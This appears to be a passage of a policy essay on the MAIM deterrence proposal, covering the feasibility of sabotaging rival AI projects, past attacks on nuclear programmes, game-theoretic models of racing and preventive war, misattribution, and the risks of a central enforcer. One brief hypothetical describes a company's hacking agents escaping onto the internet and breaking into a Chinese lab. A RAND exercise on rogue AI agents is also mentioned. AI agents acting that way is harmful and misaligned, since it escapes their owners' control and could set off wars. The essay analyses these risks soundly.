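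Hendrycks and colleagues assume that sabotage would be fairly easy. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, disputed this in a commentary called *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, and Mazarr repeats its main objections in his later essay. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious moment to attack.

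Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. If he is right, sabotage would be badly timed but also less necessary, because no single step would give either country an overwhelming lead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a much more sudden change once machines take over the research. A faster change would give a rival more reason to act but less time to be sure.

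*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gives another example of a vague threat that deters. No NATO country has said precisely what a Russian jet would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no country would ever shoot.

### One project or hundreds of buildings

The number of targets an attacker faces depends on what it wants to stop. A commenter defending MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney says states could cripple any large project today because frontier data centres are few and their security is terrible. Mazarr's count of hundreds includes everything a country could use to carry on developing AI.

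Suppose a country has two million AI chips in 200 data centres, and the forbidden training run uses 100,000 of them in one building. Destroying the building ends the run, but 95% of the chips survive. The owner could start again on chips that had been serving ordinary customers, perhaps within weeks. The attacker would then have to find the new site and strike again, or attack so much of the industry that the operation could hardly be called limited.

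Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined owner to rebuild, move its training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. MIRI adds that a cyberattack meant to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies. The owner would probably notice and switch off the power before the attack damaged most of the chips.

Defenders of MAIM reply that all this takes time. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against spies, hackers, missiles and supply cuts would make it much less competitive. Delaney agrees, adding that a rival might catch up in the meantime. This argument is good for the next few years, because nobody can quickly move today's largest data centres into bunkers, but it's weaker over a decade. Mazarr wants the United States to start hiding, dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure now. Sabotage is easy today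 because the industry grew up without expecting attack, and it will become harder if governments take this advice.

Delaney mentions that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a whole country and might set AI back by years. Such an attack would answer the objection about numbers, but it is also the threat a government would be least likely to carry out.

### When delay is enough

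Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice the damage from sabotage and return to an earlier saved version, as MIRI points out. They would then lose only the work done since that version was saved.

MIRI also reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both countries' AI programmes continued more slowly. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. It admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers believed sabotage could do, which is the point in dispute.

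Still, delay can matter a great deal to a rival that fears domination. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, it ends up three months behind. The commenter defending MAIM counts the theft of a model as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap, even though the victim loses nothing. But the former leader then has the same motive to attack, and the likely outcome is the one from the games, where each side keeps slowing the other down.

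A rival that fears loss of control gains less from delay. Two projects that each arrive two years late are no safer unless someone uses those years for safety research or a treaty. After a delay, the next attempt may also need fewer chips. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, an estimate that MIRI's treaty drafters use, a project that resumes after two years needs only a ninth as many.

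Sabotage might also make a finished model hard to use. Delaney suggests that attackers could plant hidden flaws in a rival's model, or just claim to have done so, and that the owner might then be unwilling to trust it with military work. Making a false claim requires almost no resources. But an owner under pressure might use the model anyway.

### Security with a gap in it

Barnett and Scher examine a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Rivals have to be able to see and disrupt each other's work, so the companies' security has to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups that would steal a model, but let in foreign governments that want to inspect or sabotage the work.

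The second half of this requirement seems to be met now, since Hendrycks and Khoja say well-resourced states can readily get information out of most AI companies. It's less clear that the same security would stop a rich criminal group. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside AI projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

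Governments can break into systems that criminals can't, but this may not last. If AI gives criminals the skills of intelligence services, companies will need stronger security, which will also shut out more governments. A government that can get in to sabotage a model can probably also copy it. A country that leads in AI would therefore expose its models to theft if it left them open to sabotage, and its companies would have to explain this to their customers.

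Barnett and Scher see ways to make the scenario more stable. States could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, or by deleting AI systems able to automate AI research, although deletion would be hard to verify. With enough of these measures, the scenario would start to resemble the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher prefer, and would need much of the same cooperation.

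Even with the right security, there might be little to sabotage. A large training run offers many opportunities for sabotage, but a small amount of further training on an existing model might give other countries no warning. Barnett and Scher also doubt that slow-moving governments would have the methods ready in time.

### What earlier attacks achieved

The best evidence about delay comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

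| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | What the owner did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Osirak, Iraq, 1981** | A reactor that had not yet started up | No agreed figure | Pursued a bomb in secret, on a much larger scale |
| **Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010** | About 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013 |
| **Israeli and American strikes, Iran, June 2025** | Much of its capacity to enrich uranium | A few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

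Israeli aircraft wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor in one attack, and France, which had supplied it, never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. A decade after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so these figures may be too high.

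Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can settle this, because it depends on what Iraq would have done with a reactor under international inspection. The secret programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to admit UN inspectors.

Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges without an airstrike, but according to MIRI it affected only about 11% of them. Obama administration officials told *The New York Times* that it had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, found the evidence of its effect inconclusive and noted that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the same period. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and later installed many more.

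In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iran and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The CIA's director said that key facilities would take years to rebuild, and a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

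Much of this disagreement was about what the bombing had missed. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. After the attack, inspectors could no longer check where it was. It was also unclear whether Iran then tried harder to get a nuclear weapon. Its foreign minister said in November 2025 that it was not enriching uranium anywhere, while analysts of satellite images had seen work continuing at a deeply buried site near Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM with American action against Iran is fair, but the attack left the attackers less able to see what remained.

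Owners don't always try harder after their project is sabotaged. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Barnett and Scher also list the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's programme. North Korea has built a bomb. Germany never did, though historians give other reasons for this besides the sabotage.

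Its reliance on advanced chips would make an AI project easier to set back than these programmes. A country that loses 100,000 of them may have to wait for one of a few foreign suppliers to replace them, if any will still sell to it. But the owner can keep copies of its models and code in many places, much as Iran could move its uranium, and that would make the project harder to set back.

The record provides even less evidence about whether any state would attack a great power. Iraq, Iran and Syria were all much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The United States held back from striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s even though China had not yet tested a bomb.

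### Stopping the fifth attempt

A saboteur may have to succeed many times. If a project has a one-in-five chance of evading disruption on each attempt, the chance that sabotage stops five attempts in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.67.

Being able to try again doesn't make the first attempt more tempting in the earlier calculations, because the owner loses another 20 points with each failure. Repetition matters when the owner is determined to continue whatever the losses, as Iraq was after 1981. To keep such an owner's chance of succeeding within five attempts below one in six, its rivals would need a greater than 96% chance of stopping each attempt.

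The same figures look better for sabotage when measured as delay. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, an owner fails four times on average before it succeeds. If each failure sets it back 18 months, the average delay is six years. Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably count this as a success for MAIM, since they want it only to gain some years.

But the chance of evasion may rise above one in five. Barnett and Scher worry that the number of usable sabotage methods could fall to zero as attackers use them up and owners strengthen their defences. If the owner's chance of evading sabotage rises from 20% on the first attempt to 30%, 40%, 50% and then 60%, it has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

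The AI models of 2026 could change these odds in either direction, because they are much better than their predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker could use them to find new ways in faster than the owner closes old ones, while the owner could use them to search its own systems first and notice intruders sooner. An attacker needs only one flaw that the owner has missed or has not had time to fix. But a country with a project worth sabotaging probably has the best models, including some that nobody outside has seen. As its lead grew, its rivals would have more reason to attack and a worse chance of succeeding. Mazarr argues that whoever reaches superintelligence before being hit can block the attack altogether.

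### Threats that can be deterred

Even a rival that could disable a project might decide not to. Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to the threat's credibility is that the target can deter the saboteur in turn. The US government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

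Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. The threat may well deter, but in this case it deters the saboteur and so protects the AI project. Its effect would depend largely on whether the United States considered a sabotaged training run comparable to an attack on the power grid.

A rough calculation shows how easily the threat of sabotage could stop being credible. Suppose a government sees an 80% chance that its rival's project will lead to domination if nobody stops it, and counts domination as a loss of 100. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 40 (0.8 × 0.5 × 100). Suppose sabotage also has a 10% chance of starting a war, which would be a loss of 300. The expected loss from war is then 30, which is less than 40, so the government attacks. With the other figures unchanged, it would not attack if sabotage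 had less than a 37.5% chance of working.

If the rival promises massive retaliation, raising the chance of war to 15%, the expected loss from war becomes 45 and the government holds back. It also holds back if the rival strengthens its defences and cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 30%, because the attack would then prevent a loss of only 24. Doubt about the project has the same effect, since sabotage would prevent a loss of only 25 if the chance of domination were 50% instead of 80%. The rival has to change only one of these numbers to make the threat of sabotage unconvincing.

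The commenter defending MAIM accepts part of this, calling the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" that is plausible but destabilising. The commenter thinks states could come to see both this threat and the hardening of data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that fortified its project and ignored repeated warnings would show its hostile intentions, making it easier for other states to justify stronger action. That might make those states more willing to act, but it would not make a fortified project easier to destroy.

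Owners may also think the threat is a bluff. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and that governments regard missile strikes on another country's civilian AI industry as far outside normal behaviour. Threats of cyberattack are easier to believe because governments already use cyberattacks against one another. A state could show it was serious by climbing the escalation ladder, though the mildest acts are the weakest evidence that it would use missiles. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

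He estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that China is the saboteur and the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

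By his own definitions, the chance of such a delay is 42% rather than 25%, because it requires only the first two steps. The 25% figure is the chance that the United States also gives in. His calculation also leaves out the case MAIM's supporters most hope for, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but even 42% is well below the five in six that deterrence required in the starting case.

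### Would a central authority be more believable?

A central authority would face the same obstacles as a rival state, including saved copies of models and underground data centres. But it might be able to arrange in advance for projects to be easier to stop. Barnett and Scher ask what a "palatable and viable version" of countries placing bombs under one another's data centres would be. One possibility is a switch at every declared site that would let the authority cut the power. The host country could still seize the site and disconnect the switch, and secret sites would have no switch.

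An international authority's orders would at least have legal standing. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. A state that destroyed a data centre on an authority's orders would probably avoid such condemnation, but it could still face retaliation from the target.

No international body has ever authorised force against a state with nuclear weapons, and a threat from one to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would probably be no more convincing than the same threat from a rival state. An international body could more believably threaten to cut off the supply of chips, because its members would risk much less by doing so. An embargo would not affect the chips the violator already had, so it would work best against a country that still needed to buy most of its chips.

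## How mutual sabotage could lead to war by mistake

Even if threats of sabotage are believable, states that rely on them could end up in a war that none of them wants. A government might attack a permitted project because it misjudged the evidence, or blame the wrong state for an attack on its own project. It might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger one. Even a government that judges all of this correctly might attack because it thinks next year will be too late.

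### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a peaceful deal that both would prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 40 to A on average (60 − 20) and 20 to B (40 − 20), so both do better with any deal that gives A between 40 and 80 and B the rest.

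Fearon gives two main reasons why states might still fight. The first is that each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The second is that one side can't credibly promise to keep a deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the second reason and concludes that it leads to war when power is about to shift greatly and quickly.

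Suppose 30 of the 100 is at stake this year and 70 later. If A fights now, it gets 40. If A waits, B can offer it at most this year's 30, and A's later share depends on how well it could fight by then. If A's chance of winning will have fallen to 50%, B will still have to leave it 15 (half of 70, minus 20). Waiting can then be worth 45, so B can offer A enough to prevent an attack. But if B's superintelligence will cut A's chance of winning to 5%, B won't have to leave it anything. Waiting is then worth at most 30, so A attacks. In this example, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 43%.

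B would promise A more, because war leaves B with only 20. But A has no reason to expect B to keep the promise once B is strong. So they fight a war that leaves both worse off than a deal would have, even though neither government has misjudged anything. If A has overestimated what B's project can do, as Germany overestimated Russia's growth before 1914, A fights a war it had no need to fight.

### When leaders would strike first

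Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They set out the variables that push a state towards preventive war and consider three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low. They also think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

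RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well the various forms of preventive action would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, including a rival that would make excessive demands once it was stronger

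The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think the first country to build AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

These findings pose problems for both sides of the argument about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Critics who warn of war have to account for its low overall probability. Supporters usually imagine the country behind disabling the leading country's project, but the RAND study suggests that they should also worry about a leading country that already has AGI attacking everyone else's projects, plausibly because it would know what the technology could do and would have better means of attack. The study's conclusions are judgements rather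 than measurements, though, and they depend on what leaders believe, which can change quickly.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. If real officials behave the same way, they will do the least checking when they are most ready to attack.

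### Why a worse disaster may not restrain anyone

Under nuclear deterrence, the fear of catastrophe makes governments more careful because greater damage from retaliation raises the prize needed to justify a first strike, as the formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* showed. If a government would lose 1 unit of value by striking and 100 from retaliation, the prize has to be worth more than about 12 units when the strike is 90% likely to succeed, and more than 910 when it is 10% likely to.

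In the paper's model of AI, the choice is whether to deploy an AGI before the rival does. Let p be the chance that the system turns out safe, D the cost of a disaster and I the cost of deploying. If it is safe, the first state to deploy it wins a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer the disaster:

- deploying first is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I
- coming second is worth −(1 − p)D

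The disaster, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/p. If I is 1 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 2, whether D is 100 or a million.

But if D is 100, the state that deploys first gains overall only if the prize is worth more than 102. For any prize between 2 and 102, each government would rather be first than second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". If D is 1,000, the region extends to 1,002, so the more dangerous the technology is, the wider the range of prizes for which governments race against their own interest.

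A government's confidence in its own engineers makes this worse. Suppose it thinks its system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45% chance. By its own estimate, going first lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 5 if D is 100. Deploying reduces its payoff by only 1, so the government would go first even if the prize were worthless.

The model has only two players, who are already racing. If one waits, the other goes ahead. The paper also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who look at the choice before the race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a game-theoretic study, finds that growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.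 So fear of disaster may help governments avoid a race but do little to slow one that has started.

The model leaves out sabotage, but it is simple to add. Unlike the decision to build, the decision to sabotage depends on the size of the disaster, D. With p still at 0.5 and D at 100, a government that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 50. An attack that works half the time saves it 25 on average. If the attack also has a 10% chance of starting a war that would cost 200, the expected loss from war is 20, so attacking is slightly better than waiting. If D is 1,000, the attack saves 250 on average, which is more than the war would cost, so the government would attack even if war were certain.

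In this model, better monitoring reassures governments as long as it shows that their rivals are far from finishing, but once it shows that a rival is close, a government that is behind may rush out its own unsafe system. The paper suggests promising the loser a share of the prize. With p at 0.5 and D at 100, its formula requires a share of about 49.5%. A government that expected to win would be unlikely to offer that much.

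### Attacks on permitted projects

MAIM assumes that a government will not start a forbidden project if it expects rivals to notice and disable it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached a similar conclusion about arms in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If every state could see its rivals arming, the threat of preventive war would deter a dangerous build-up without a war. But if a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

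They also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. Suppose a rival's success would do a government 100 units of harm, and an attack would do it 10, including the risk of war. If the attack is certain to work, it is worthwhile once the government thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the project is forbidden. If every project attacked were just above that threshold, about nine in ten would be innocent. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the government needs to be more than 20% sure.

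Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states keep their data centres vulnerable. Sabotage would then be more likely to work, which would make the threat more convincing but also lower the amount of suspicion needed to justify an attack. Most alarms from national intelligence may be false, so a government that attacks when it sees a 10% chance of a violation would hit many permitted projects. Inspections would help by clearing innocent sites before anyone attacked them.

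Scholars disagree about how uncertainty affects the risk of war. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how close it is and governments may miscalculate. On this view, faster development could make the world more stable. RAND's abstract *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could create especially strong pressure to attack, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. The effect probably depends largely on whether leaders think they will have another chance to act.

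### Blaming the wrong state

A state whose project has failed has to work out whether anyone attacked it and, if so, who. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But the victim may still retaliate, and it may pick the wrong country.

Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky model this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). Several potential attackers face one defender, who has only uncertain evidence of who struck and wants to punish only the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. For example, suppose one attacker strikes four times a year and another strikes once. With no other evidence, there is a 20% chance that the second carried out any given attack. If the first starts striking nine times a year,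 that chance falls to 10%, so the second is less likely to be blamed when it strikes.

In the AI case, Russia is an obvious candidate for the second rival. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run during a crisis with China, the US government might well suspect China first.

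Better forensics doesn't always solve this. In the model, deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms or misses an attack it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong state. Deterrence can get worse if the defender starts detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute, or waits for too much certainty before responding.

An attack may also have no state behind it. Suppose an American company is testing how well its AI agents can hack and accidentally leaves them connected to the internet. Hundreds of them work together and break into a Chinese AI laboratory.

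The case is hypothetical, but the Chinese government could easily mistake such an accident for sabotage. Its investigators would find a large, coordinated intrusion from the systems of a leading American company. The company might take days to work out that its own agents were responsible, and its explanation would then sound much like the excuse a government would give if it had ordered the attack.

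A rival state might also give little weight to an AI company's independence from its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

Accidents like this would also weaken evidence that now points to a state. Suppose a rival state causes one serious incident a year and accidents cause ten. Investigators find signs of a large, coordinated operation in 90% of state attacks but only 5% of accidents. When they find these signs, the chance that a state was responsible is about 64%. If half of the accidents came to involve AI agents that coordinate with each other and leave the same signs, that chance would fall to about 15%. A government relying on its old experience would still put it at 64%, more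 than four times too high.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes an exercise based on a bigger incident of this kind. Participants played a committee of the National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents. The channel should help them explain incidents to each other faster, but an explanation will only help if a government that suspects sabotage believes it.

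### Misreading the ladder

MAIM's escalation ladder, from espionage up to wider hostilities, is supposed to keep a conflict limited, but it works only if both sides agree on which rung they are on. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that a government that finds foreign hackers in its networks can't easily tell whether they came to gather information or to prepare an attack. In an AI laboratory, the access a spy needs to copy a model may also be enough to corrupt it.

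Covert sabotage can fail as a warning because the target may not recognize it as sabotage. Suppose one state secretly spoils a rival's training run to show that the project has gone too far. If the rival's engineers mistake the damage for a bug, they fix it and carry on. Believing that its warning was ignored, the first state escalates to an open attack, which the rival sees as unprovoked.

An attack may also damage more than the attacker intended. Patell and Guest note that the US Defense Department has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards to develop AI for it. If an American company trained its next model in a data centre that also served the armed forces, an attack meant to stop the training could disrupt military systems too. American commanders might wonder whether a larger attack was coming.

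Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that protecting a project against sabotage can rule out the milder forms of attack and leave only the violent ones. The RAND study, by contrast, recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting.

Both can be right, depending on what a project is protected against. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 if it leaves a rival's project alone, and a war would cost it 150. A cyberattack has a 2% chance of starting a war and a missile strike has a 30% chance. The government compares what each attack would save it with the expected loss from war:

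| Rival's project | Cyberattack | Missile strike | Best choice | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected** (cyberattack works 50% of the time, missiles 90%) | +27 | +9 | Cyberattack | 2% |
| **Protected against hackers only** (4%, 90%) | −0.6 | +9 | Missile strike | 30% |
| **Also dispersed and fortified** (4%, 60%) | −0.6 | −9 | No attack | 0% |

In this example, full protection is the safest option against deliberate attacks, and protection against hackers alone is by far the most dangerous. But companies can improve their cybersecurity much faster than they can disperse or bury their data centres, so a country aiming for full protection would probably spend some years protected only against hackers. Its rivals would also see that their chance to attack was disappearing. And once a project is safe from attack, rivals can no longer deter its owner by threatening to disable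 it, as MAIM requires.

### Convincing a rival that it is safe

A state could instead try to make its rivals less afraid of what it would do with a superintelligence. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. In their version, the United States would commit not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI let it do so easily.

A government can't prove its peaceful intentions with words alone, since an aggressive government would say the same thing. States therefore use costly signals, which are actions that reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives because the government gives up or risks something by taking them. One kind, called tying hands, makes breaking a promise later more harmful to the government that made it. For example, a US president might publicly vow never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage America's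 reputation.

Patell and Guest see two problems with this. First, a government that wanted domination might value it so much that it would accept almost any loss of reputation, so it could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough not to care. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Second, intentions change. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American government, they might not trust the next one, or might expect power to corrupt the people who had it.

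They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it hard or impossible for the United States to attack its rivals' sovereignty even if it wanted to. Their ideas include hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, and more speculative mechanisms that depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They accept that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that only the United States will get powerful new capabilities.

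A real adversary would be less certain, which makes it easier for America to avert an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, a 50% chance that America would get one if it is, and a 50% chance that America would then use it to destroy their state. Together, these imply a 12.5% chance that America would destroy their state this way. If Chinese leaders would attack at anything above 10%, America would only need to lower the third probability from 50% to below 40%. If they were certain of the first two conditions, America would have to lower it to below 10%.

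Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who doubt such promises, don't consider whether states could deliberately build trust. Building trust would be worth trying, but it would address only part of the fear behind MAIM, because a rival that fully trusted American intentions could still worry that America would lose control of its AI.

### Would the danger exist without MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to warnings about escalation by arguing that superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM. This is mostly right about the fear of a closing window. In Powell's reasoning, a state attacks because its rival is about to become much stronger, whether or not it has a doctrine of sabotage. The suicide region doesn't depend on states knowing about MAIM either.

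The reply is weaker as a defence of MAIM as a policy. Even if states would sabotage each other by default, deliberately strengthening the arrangement has its own effects on the risk of war. Some measures, such as agreed red lines, inspections and an escalation ladder that both sides understand, should reduce that risk, but others could increase it.

One is that governments would come to treat sabotage as normal. In the example of the 11 incidents, AI agents had lowered the chance that a state was behind an incident with the usual signs to about 15%. If rivals caused five incidents a year instead of one, that chance would rise to about 47%. Governments would have good reason to be more suspicious, and would retaliate for more accidents.

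MAIM also depends on leaders believing that superintelligence could be decisive, because otherwise they have no reason to threaten anyone over it. According to the RAND study, preventive attacks are most likely when leaders believe this. Clark calls this a trap for anyone who advises governments on AI, since telling leaders how powerful the technology may become could make war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would not solve the problem, but advisers could at least tell them how uncertain the forecasts are.

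Whether MAIM makes war more or less likely depends largely on how often states would have to carry out their threats of sabotage. Suppose that without MAIM, the race has a 20% chance of producing a major confrontation over ten years, and one confrontation in four ends in war, so the chance of war is 5%. Suppose also that MAIM halves the chance of a confrontation, but each additional act of sabotage has a 0.5% chance of starting a war by itself. Five additional acts would bring the chance of war back to about 5%, and 20 would raise it to about 12%.

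The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is over how often states would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat alone to be enough to deter states. If so, there would be few attacks and MAIM would make the world safer. In the tabletop exercises described by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), players commonly sabotaged each other and neither side stopped. If real governments did the same, each attack would be another chance for one of them to misjudge what the other was doing.

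## How a central enforcer could abuse its power

If one international authority decided when to act against AI projects, rival governments would have fewer chances to attack each other by mistake. But every country would have to live with whatever else the authority chose to do. The argument against giving anyone that much power has four steps:

1. To stop any state that builds a forbidden AI, the authority must be stronger than each of them.
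2. It could use the same strength for other purposes.
3. Nobody outside it would be able to stop it.
4. A single failure could therefore be permanent.

This worry is older than AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred separate states, even in constant danger of war, to a single power that had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from a balance of powers in "their most vigorous competition".

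Kant thought that states should, in principle, submit to shared laws backed by force, as individuals do, but he expected them to refuse and proposed a voluntary league instead. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of his argument, discusses the risk that a "state of states" set up by coercion would be despotic. An AI treaty that countries joined freely would avoid part of this danger, although MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict countries that never signed it.

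The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship. An authority over AI would become a singleton only if its power over AI let it control everything else that mattered.

### Does it have to be stronger than every state?

An authority with no forces of its own can outweigh a state if other countries lend it theirs. Suppose one country has 40% of the world's military power, another has 30%, and the rest share the other 30%. If the strongest country breaks the limit, the others can oppose it with 60%. Their coalition would break up if the authority ordered something that most of them opposed, so it would be hard to use for tyranny. But if the two strongest countries worked together, they would have 70%, and the rest could not stop them.

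Nuclear weapons make such sums misleading, because a country that has them can resist a much stronger coalition. This limits abuse as well as enforcement, since an authority that can't force the United States to close a data centre also can't force it to change its government.

Some proposals involve a body stronger than every state. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that a future invention might devastate civilisation unless the world first acquires much better policing and global governance. For an imaginary world in which a nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker, he suggests that every country could dismantle its nuclear weapons under inspection, while a global institution might keep an arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild theirs. States that had given up their weapons could hardly resist that institution if it abused its power.

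### Could it use its power for other purposes?

How easily an authority could misuse its power depends on its tools. Soldiers can occupy a parliament as well as a data centre, whereas a switch that cuts the power to AI chips can only stop those chips. But if a country's banks and hospitals come to depend on AI, the authority could threaten to switch off the chips unless the country gave in on some unrelated dispute.

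The most dangerous tool a central enforcer could abuse would be advanced AI. If the enforcer is a joint project that builds such AI for its members, its staff might be tempted to use it for themselves. An authority that only prevents superintelligence would have no such AI to misuse.

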